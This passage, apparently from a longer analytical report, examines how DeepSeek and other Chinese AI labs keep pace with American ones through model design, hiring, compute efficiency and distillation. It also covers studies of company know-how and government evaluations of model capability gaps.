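The idea came from one young researcher, who had been summarising how attention methods had changed over the years and thought of designing an alternative. Liang said the company then formed a team for it, which took months to get it working.

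### Smaller experts

DeepSeek's second design changed the mixture-of-experts model, the type that Arcee later used for Trinity Large. DeepSeek split the model's sub-networks, called experts, into smaller ones and used more of them at a time. A model with 16 experts that uses two at a time has 120 possible pairs. Cutting each expert into four gives 64, and the model can use eight at a time for the same amount of computing. That allows about 4.4 billion combinations, so the model can match its experts to each token much more precisely.

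DeepSeek also kept a few experts active for every token. These can learn what is useful throughout, such as basic grammar, so the specialised experts don't each have to learn it. V2 has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion for each token, while V3 has 671 billion and uses 37 billion.

A model like this can end up sending nearly everything to a few of its experts. Developers had usually discouraged this with a penalty during training, but the penalty competes with the goal of predicting text well. For V3, DeepSeek dropped most of the penalty and gave each expert a small adjustable handicap, which rises when the expert is overloaded and falls when it is underused. Arcee later had to improve this method, which suggests that a published design can still be hard to use.

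Together with other changes, the two designs made V2 42.5% cheaper to train than DeepSeek's previous large model and let it generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and set off a price war among Chinese companies.

### Engineering or discovery

For both designs, little-known researchers found a better way to carry out a general idea that a star had published years earlier. Noam Shazeer, later a founder of Character.AI, built experts into language models with colleagues in 2017 and proposed sharing keys and values between heads in 2019. Compressing large tables of numbers into smaller ones was also a familiar technique.

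DeepSeek's techniques were inventions, but fairly modest ones. They made existing abilities much cheaper, which is a classic engineering achievement, but they gave models no new ability and revealed nothing as surprising as the finding that larger models would reliably get better. Yet DeepSeek could not have copied latent attention, because nobody had built it. Somebody had to think of it, guess that it would work in a large model and solve the problem of word order, which counts as research taste even by a strict definition.

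The chief analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis said the V2 paper might be the best of the year, and a former OpenAI employee used its training setup for his own models. Moonshot later used both designs in Kimi K2. Liang, however, called V2 quite ordinary by the standards of what happens every day in the United States. He thought it surprised Americans because a Chinese company was contributing to innovation instead of following.

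R1's simple training method belongs in the same category, since DeepSeek found it without seeing OpenAI's. None of this put the company in the lead. In its own paper, DeepSeek places V4, its April 2026 model, about three to six months behind the frontier, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. DeepSeek's people could therefore do original work while the company was still catching up overall.

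### Second-tier, or unnoticed?

In 2023, most of DeepSeek's researchers were second-tier talent by the usual criteria. By early 2025, the people who built V3 and R1 had clearly done frontier work. Their reputation changed in less than two years, but it is unclear how much their ability changed.

The people who built DeepSeek's models may have been top researchers who had gone unnoticed. Liang picked them from new graduates of China's best universities, who had already come through several very competitive rounds of selection. They had no record of frontier work because few Chinese companies were attempting it. Liang himself said in 2024 that people underestimate China's top talent because so little of the country's work is hard enough to reveal it.

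In the leaked transcript, by contrast, Liang calls his staff very ordinary people. He describes the search for new ideas as a lucky dip that anyone can try, and says he can't tell whether the winners have more talent. But he has reason to play down their talent, since praising individuals would tell rivals whom to hire. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* interprets the remark as part of a deliberate effort to avoid glorifying particular researchers.

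Other Chinese companies could hire from the same universities, and most of them achieved less, so good graduates can't fully explain DeepSeek's success. Liang may be the closest DeepSeek has to a star. Industry insiders described him as very rare in China because he understands both infrastructure and model design and can also raise resources. His name is on all of the company's main papers. Before 2023 he had no record in language models either, but he had spent years running large clusters of chips.

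Luo Fuli, a key developer of V2 and a member of DeepSeek's core team, joined the electronics company Xiaomi in late 2025 to lead its model programme. Xiaomi has since released models that beat DeepSeek's on several benchmarks, according to GMT8 Press' *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise*. This is some evidence that Luo's ability didn't depend on DeepSeek's help, but it is only one case, and Xiaomi also had plenty of money and DeepSeek's published methods to work from.

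The group seems better described as "unproven" than "second-tier". Its members were probably far better than the average engineer when they arrived, and they then got two years of practice at a scale few people their age get anywhere. DeepSeek is strong evidence that such people don't need to train abroad or work under a famous researcher, but much weaker evidence that any team of competent engineers could have done the same.

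### What the market paid

DeepSeek paid well by Chinese standards, but far less than star researchers earn. Zhang (2025) reported in *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek offers competitive salaries to attract top-tier talent* that in February 2025, just after R1 made the company famous, it advertised jobs for deep-learning researchers at up to 110,000 yuan a month. With 14 monthly payments a year, the maximum was 1.54 million yuan, or about $211,000. That is less than a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates an ordinary researcher at a frontier lab earns.

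Other companies soon offered far more to people who had worked at DeepSeek. By December 2024, Xiaomi had made Luo a multi-million offer, according to TMTPOST's *Xiaomi CEO Offers Multi-Million Salary to Recruit 95-Generation AI Genius* (2024). In April 2026, ByteDance hired Guo Daya, one of four people DeepSeek named as core contributors to both its 2024 coding model and R1. Guo's pay could average 100 million yuan a year, depending on the value of stock options, according to unnamed sources cited in Wang's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (2026). That is about 65 times the maximum in the advertisement.

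The two figures aren't for the same job, and Guo may have earned much more at DeepSeek than a new recruit, but a gap that large is hard to explain by skill alone. ByteDance was probably paying both for the ability that rivals had seen from R1 and for Guo's knowledge of which DeepSeek experiments had failed. If so, employers had badly undervalued these researchers before their results came out, and a company that is good at spotting unproven researchers can hire them cheaply only for a short time.

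Staff departures reportedly helped persuade DeepSeek to raise outside money for the first time, and it attached an anti-poaching condition to the deal. Momentum Works reports that the round raised 50 billion yuan in May 2026, 40% of it from Liang himself.

DeepSeek's V4 paper lists nearly 300 research and engineering staff and marks only ten as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). But at least five of the company's core researchers have left since the second half of 2025, from areas including base models and reasoning.

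Liang reportedly told investors that the shortage of AI talent was temporary, because an industry can train many people in two or three years. That may well be true of skilled engineers in general, but ByteDance's offer to Guo suggests that people who had already built a leading Chinese model were still scarce three years after DeepSeek began training models.

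## How much of a model's performance is company know-how: a study of 809 models

DeepSeek had able people, plenty of chips and a founder who understood both, so its case alone can't show how much each contributed. Comparing many companies gives a better idea. If two companies use the same amount of compute at about the same time and one regularly gets better models, it must know or have something the other lacks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes this comparison for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

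### How the calculation works

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

ln(yᵢ ÷ (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(cᵢ) + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is the score of model i as a fraction. The left side is the score's log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50%, positive above that and negative below. Log-odds rise fairly steadily with compute, whereas the score itself flattens out as it nears 100%. The terms on the right are:

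- β₀, a constant.
- cᵢ, the compute of the training run, at six operations per parameter per token of training data. β is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.
- δₜ, progress shared by the whole field, meaning the advantage of coming out in a later period. There are three periods, the first lasting twelve months and the other two nine months each.
- νⱼ, the company effect, meaning how much better company j's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and period.
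- εᵢ, everything else about the single model, such as an unusual specialisation.

The estimate of β is 0.79. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of 0, so ten times the compute raises its log-odds to 0.79, a score of about 69%.

Dividing a company effect by β and raising 10 to the result converts the effect into a multiple of compute. DeepSeek's effect is 0.282 and β is 0.789, which gives 10^0.357, or about 2.3. DeepSeek therefore gets as much from its compute as a small developer would from 2.3 times as much. That advantage would raise a 50% score to about 57%.

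### Compute at the frontier

Compute explains 32% of the differences in performance among all 809 models, company effects about 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remainder, nearly half, is specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues put the company share at 14–18% in their summary, but it reaches 34% in some subsets of the data.

The study also broke down two changes over time: the improvement in the best model and the fall in the compute that a major developer needed to score 15%.

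| Source of the change in log-odds | Best model, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Single model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The compute behind the best model rose about 5,000-fold, which alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise its share at the frontier as 80–90%.

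The figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on only two models, Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 was not the best model of its period, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That estimate, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is some 190 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

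The value of β is also uncertain for large models. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. At that rate, compute explains about 1.7 points of the 2.5-point improvement, which is still most of it. Compute was also the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped every model with a LifeArchitect.ai estimate. So compute does seem to matter most at the frontier, but "80–90%" is too precise.

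### Know-how in smaller models

Company know-how and shared progress mattered much more for small models. Together they allowed Minitron 4B to slightly outscore Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction in compute was about 8,000-fold.

The real saving is smaller than this. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model it had already trained, then distilling the original into the smaller version. The count includes Minitron's final training but not the larger model's training.

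Models from the same company also differed widely. After adjusting for compute and period, a developer's models at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. That gap is equivalent to the difference between scoring 50% and 78%, and it is larger than the company effect of every major developer except Microsoft and Nvidia. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold.

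Much of this probably reflects what each model was for, since a company that tunes a model to write code won't expect it to do well on a general exam. But the finding still counts against the view that a model's quality depends mostly on who works at the company, because largely the same staff made the good models and the bad ones.

### Which companies look efficient

The table gives the effects that Mertens and colleagues estimated for the ten major developers, converted into compute and into scores.

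| Developer | Company effect | Efficiency compared with small developers | What a 50% score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 61 times | 80% |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60 times | 80% |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 23 times | 74% |
| xAI | 0.89 | 13 times | 71% |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10 times | 69% |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 9 times | 68% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 7 times | 66% |
| Google | 0.63 | 6 times | 65% |
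| Meta | 0.54 | 5 times | 63% |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 times | 57% |

Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI ranks ahead of OpenAI, and DeepSeek ranks last. Hardly anyone in the industry would put these companies' researchers in that order.

Distillation is a fairly simple explanation for Microsoft's 60-fold advantage. The company's best-known models of the period were the small Phi models, and Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that the earlier ones largely distilled GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4, so that training isn't counted in Microsoft's total. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the older example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from with 3% of the compute.

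Microsoft still had some know-how of its own. Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4 beat GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions, which it could not have done by imitation alone. Nobody knows how much of the 60-fold figure would remain if the compute count included a share of GPT-4's.

DeepSeek's last place is probably a mistake in the other direction. Mertens and colleagues put V3's training at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which includes V3's training. They seem to have multiplied the training tokens by all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but the model uses only 37 billion for each token. Counting only those would make V3 look about 18 times as efficient, though DeepSeek's company effect also depends on its other models.

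The estimates for the companies that pay the most for star researchers are too uncertain to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI apparently have no more than three models each in the data, and none of their effects is statistically significant. A rough 95% range for OpenAI's efficiency runs from a fifth of a small developer's to more than 500 times a small developer's.

The ranking also changes with the sample. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic rank highest, which fits their reputations better, and Nvidia drops from first to last.

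### What company effects can say about talent

Mertens and colleagues list engineering skill among the possible causes of the company effect, along with good data, teacher models and fine-tuning methods. A company can buy some of these, so even a perfectly measured company effect would not be a measure of its people.

A brilliant researcher's work could also end up in any part of the equation. If the company publishes the idea and everyone adopts it, the gain counts as shared progress. If only one model uses it, the gain counts as an effect of that model. If the researcher persuades the company to train a model ten times bigger, or works out how to keep that many chips running, the gain counts as compute. Amodei's early bet on larger networks would therefore count as compute in this study, although very few people were willing to make that bet.

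The equation also leaves out experiment compute, which is a serious omission because Epoch AI finds that most compute spending at AI labs goes on experiments. If two companies train models of the same size, but one first runs a thousand trials to find the best recipe, that company's model will be better. The equation will count the difference as company know-how, even though much of it came from having more chips.

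Another problem makes the know-how advantage of major developers look smaller than it is. Most of the 809 models are versions of 211 base models, and small developers often start from a base model that a company such as Meta or Alibaba has released. Many of the small developers in the comparison are therefore using some of the large companies' know-how.

Finally, the data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they couldn't count the compute those models use while answering. When they included the ten models, compute mattered somewhat less at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Epoch AI says models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

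Data up to 2026 support the same conclusion. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of pretraining compute. Estimates from older models predicted the range of newer models' scores well on four of six benchmarks. In mathematics, the attainable score for the same compute kept rising. Reasoning training helps most in mathematics, so a study of recent models would probably find a larger role for know-how than Mertens and colleagues did.

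### Do new methods need large compute?

If compute matters most at the frontier, skilled researchers with few chips might still lead by inventing better methods, but only if they can discover those methods without much compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) are the most pessimistic about this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study estimated that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the best-known improvements and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. When they added published estimates for other improvements, the total was still below 100-fold.

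Gundlach and colleagues think the rest comes from methods that help more as models grow. In their comparison, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the earlier LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a compute advantage of about 350-fold. That advantage and DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers were making models too big for their training text together make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

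On this view, small developers gain much less than large ones from the same published method. They may also overlook a good method, because it could help very little, or even hurt, at the size they can afford to test.

This evidence has limits. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI calls extrapolating from there to frontier scale heroic. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a survey that found scaling estimates from small models unreliable. Neil Thompson co-wrote both MIT studies, so they are not independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that labs may have found methods suited to large models because they were building large models. If compute stayed scarce for a long time, researchers might instead find methods that make better use of small training runs.

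Past discoveries are more encouraging for small teams. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked up the original experiments behind 36 techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the experiments used no more compute than GPT-2's training run, and about half needed no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight older chips.

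Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique. Counting failed attempts and later tests on larger models would raise the totals. The compute needed is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that the typical technique will take 10²⁴ operations to develop by 2028. That is about three times the compute used to train GPT-3 and beyond the reach of most universities.

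Researchers have also disagreed about this issue because they count different things as a discovery. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classed the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as methods whose main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a member of that team concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the article's LessWrong copy replied that researchers had first found the transformer, mixture-of-experts and shared attention keys at tiny scale, using about an hour of computing on one modern chip. Barnett's figures support the commenter on where the ideas came from. But a company still needs a large training run to learn how much an idea helps, and the company that can afford the run may not be the one that had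 the idea. For example, Google researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3.

Finding better data may take less compute than finding better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the leading public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections from the same years. At the small scale they tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The recipes and data were all public, so any company could have had both gains. Patel and Han add that the recipes probably helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a small test can't measure, and that careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

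Economists have also tried to estimate directly whether researchers can replace research compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If labs can easily switch between researchers and compute, a 1% rise in relative wages should come with a rise of more than 1% in compute per employee. They estimated 2.6%, which suggests that researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

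When Whitfill and Wu assumed instead that what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, their estimate fell to about zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The data can't show which version is right.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if a method's advantage grows with compute, a lab with enough chips will notice it even if the first attempt is clumsy. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so someone would soon find it. A lab with little compute would see a much smaller advantage in its tests and would need better research taste to pursue the idea. Taste would therefore matter most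 to labs with little compute, which are also the least able to pay for it.

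## How Chinese labs follow the frontier with less compute

Most Chinese AI labs have able researchers but far fewer chips than their American rivals. Even so, they have rarely been more than a year behind since 2023. Different evaluators reach different conclusions about whether the gap is narrowing, holding steady or widening.

### The lag on two measures

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025, but the gap in scores varied widely. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, puts the gap at approximately 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and nine in November 2025.

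The gap reopened because Chinese scores stopped rising. In Epoch AI's data, a reasoning model from Alibaba scored 145.3 in July 2025. Flagship models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between September and December all came within a point of that score, while the American frontier rose by six or seven points.

Progress resumed in 2026. SCSP puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, at 158, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, the five-point gap is about four months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about eight points above GPT-5, which puts it roughly level with Kimi K3, so the lag could be as short as three months.

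The US government estimates a longer lag. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models like students sitting the same exam. It assumes that the chance of model i solving task j is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

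where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. It estimates both from results on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to five fields, and rescales ability so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which is 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

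On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old, though the company conceded in its paper a lag of three to six months. CAISI's results, in percentages, suggest why the estimates differ.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
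| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench, private (rewriting software in another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 nearly keeps up on the well-known public tests in the first three rows. It falls far behind on the other three, none of which DeepSeek had reported, and two of those use questions that developers can't easily train on. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results. As a US agency, it may have reasons to want American models ahead, but it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result to check its set-up. It also found V4 cheaper to run than the closest American model on five of seven tests. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, had found them behind on both cost and performance.

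### Hacking tests and the newest models

Kimi K3 shows the same unevenness. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 real weaknesses in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best American models ran code of their choice, the most serious kind of break-in, in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 never did.

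This looks like a much bigger gap than four months, but American models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking ability that April. When the leaders move that fast, a follower only a few months behind can still lack the most important ability. UK AISI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months in earlier tests and by four to seven in June 2026, so the hacking lag was not growing when measured in time. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for a later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's hacking index.

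| Chinese model | Release | American level it reached | Lag | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months | CAISI, five fields |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, November 2025 to February 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI, hacking |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 3–4 months | Epoch AI's index |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Not named | 6–7 months | Epoch AI's index, hacking |

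Headlines mostly report the gap as a percentage, which is nearly useless here. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gave a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, a record low. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. But on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, an October version of V4.1 Flash scored 58.95 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). DeepSeek was therefore 3% or 20% behind that autumn, depending on the benchmark. Scores are closer together on easy tests, and neither percentage can be converted into how many months behind DeepSeek was.

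Chinese labs' lag was probably growing again by late 2026. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September as newer American models overtook it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the same index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so the 18-point gap overstates how far they had slipped since July.

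### A tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. That ratio is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the well-known Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

A follower can partly make up for having less compute by using it better. The gap that matters is

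effective gap = (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) × (leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency)

If the leader has ten times the compute, the follower needs to be ten times as efficient to match it. A technique that doubles the efficiency of both labs leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. Efficiency gains therefore help the follower catch up only if they improve its efficiency more than the leader's.

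Compute alone does not determine how well a model performs, even at the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations and that xAI used about 120 times as many for Grok 4, a figure it labels speculative. Grok 4 scored only about two points higher. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models were inefficient for their size. This comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments.

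### Inventing and copying

A lab short of chips has good reason to invent methods that use fewer of them. Epoch AI adds that it can take bigger risks on its final runs, since a failed run costs it less than it would cost a frontier lab. Moonshot has been good at finding such methods. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that the Muon optimiser had doubled what the company's models learned from each token, once the team had found a way to keep training stable. A newer attention design ran six to ten times as fast as the usual one. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates a shortened record of the talks.

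Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that poorer labs invent faster overall, because ideas need testing at scale and the biggest advances so far have come from companies with plenty of compute. The richer labs also have excellent researchers. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek and Moonshot make the problem worse for themselves by publishing their methods, because companies with ten times as many chips can soon use the same efficiency gains.

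Copying can stop a follower from falling further behind on methods, but it can't by itself make up for missing chips. Suppose the leader has ten times the compute and its methods double in efficiency every year. If the follower copies all of them six months late, the leader's methods are about 1.4 times as efficient, and the gap in effective compute is about 14 times. If the follower could copy everything instantly, the gap would still be ten times.

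Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy the leaders' findings instantly. Research on other industries also suggests that companies get fairly modest benefits from each other's research. One paper Epoch AI cites found that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2% or 3%. People who move between labs also carry training recipes in both directions.

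### How distillation works

Distillation is different because it helps poorer labs more than the leader. It lets them learn from a model they could not have afforded to build, which the leader already owns.

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns from the full list of probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. Training reduces

loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

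where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The student thus learns which other words the teacher considered, and how seriously. A rival who uses the teacher over the internet usually sees only the text. For each token, p is then 1 for the word that the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, and the student learns much less from each example. People in the industry call both methods distillation.

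The small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers are the best public illustration of how much one model can learn from another. They were trained on 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens. The table gives scores in percent, as collected by Epoch AI, and the number of parameters active for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (hard science) |
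|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. Distillation therefore appears to save orders of magnitude of compute when measured on MATH, but only several times when measured on GPQA. The smallest student barely beat guessing on GPQA's four-choice questions. Step-by-step methods seem to fit into a small model much better than knowledge does.

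There is little evidence on broader abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models, which learned from larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters. Yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons, though the smaller model does noticeably worse on some other tests. From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation improves efficiency several-fold. That might shrink a tenfold gap to a threefold one, which would help a great deal but not close it.

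### Anthropic's accusation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba. The table converts SCSP's exchange counts into tokens, using Nathan Lambert's rough assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange, and compares each total with the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1.

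| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Implied tokens | Compared with R1's distillation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 billion | 72 times |

Lambert thought a quantity like MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of Anthropic releasing it, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

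The counts come from Anthropic, a competitor that wants tighter controls on Chinese labs, although the FBI and two other US agencies made the same general accusation in September. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation is behind their progress. Epoch AI mentions suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on DeepSeek's data. It also mentions an analysis of favourite words and phrases that hints DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give either claim.

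Even if all the numbers are right, they don't match the quality of the models. DeepSeek allegedly collected less data this way than it generated from its own R1, and Moonshot built the strongest model of the four with about an eighth of Alibaba's count. This is only a rough check, because the periods differ and the Moonshot figure predates Kimi K3 by several months. SCSP, which wants much stronger action against distillation, accepts that benchmark scores can't distinguish its effects from those of genuine Chinese engineering.

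### What distillation can't supply

Even with distillation, a lab needs trial and error in simulated environments to train a model to work through long tasks, and it has to build those environments itself. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said at the Beijing conference that GLM-4.5 had done well on programming benchmarks, but when users asked it for a complete game in the style of *Plants vs. Zombies*, it produced one full of bugs. Zhipu then collected a large number of real programming environments and ran reinforcement learning in them to improve the model. Claude's answers might have helped Zhipu start, but they could not have replaced the environments.

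Distilled models also tend to be narrower than the models they learn from. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the best American models. The benchmark scores are real, but they overstate how well the model does on other tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible because, although the testers switched off the American models' safeguards against hacking requests, the public versions have them, so a rival would have had few good answers to learn from.

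The leader can also restrict distillation by keeping its best model private, selling it only to chosen customers or hiding its chains of thought, as OpenAI did with o1. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek was reportedly having trouble with such measures by November. Distillation also doesn't help a lab that has taken the lead.

### Three views from Beijing

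At the end of the January conference, panel moderator Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20% and called that very optimistic. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability was quite high. But when Li asked which company would lead the next big change in method, Yao named OpenAI.

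Yao said that Chinese teams are extremely good once somebody has proved that a thing can be done, and can basically work it out within months, even something as hard as pretraining. In Yao's view, they are much less willing to take on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether any approach will work. Yao attributed this to the business environment, culture and time, since OpenAI had started a year or so earlier and the habit of taking on such problems takes years to form. Yao also thought that Chinese labs, except DeepSeek, care too much about leaderboards.

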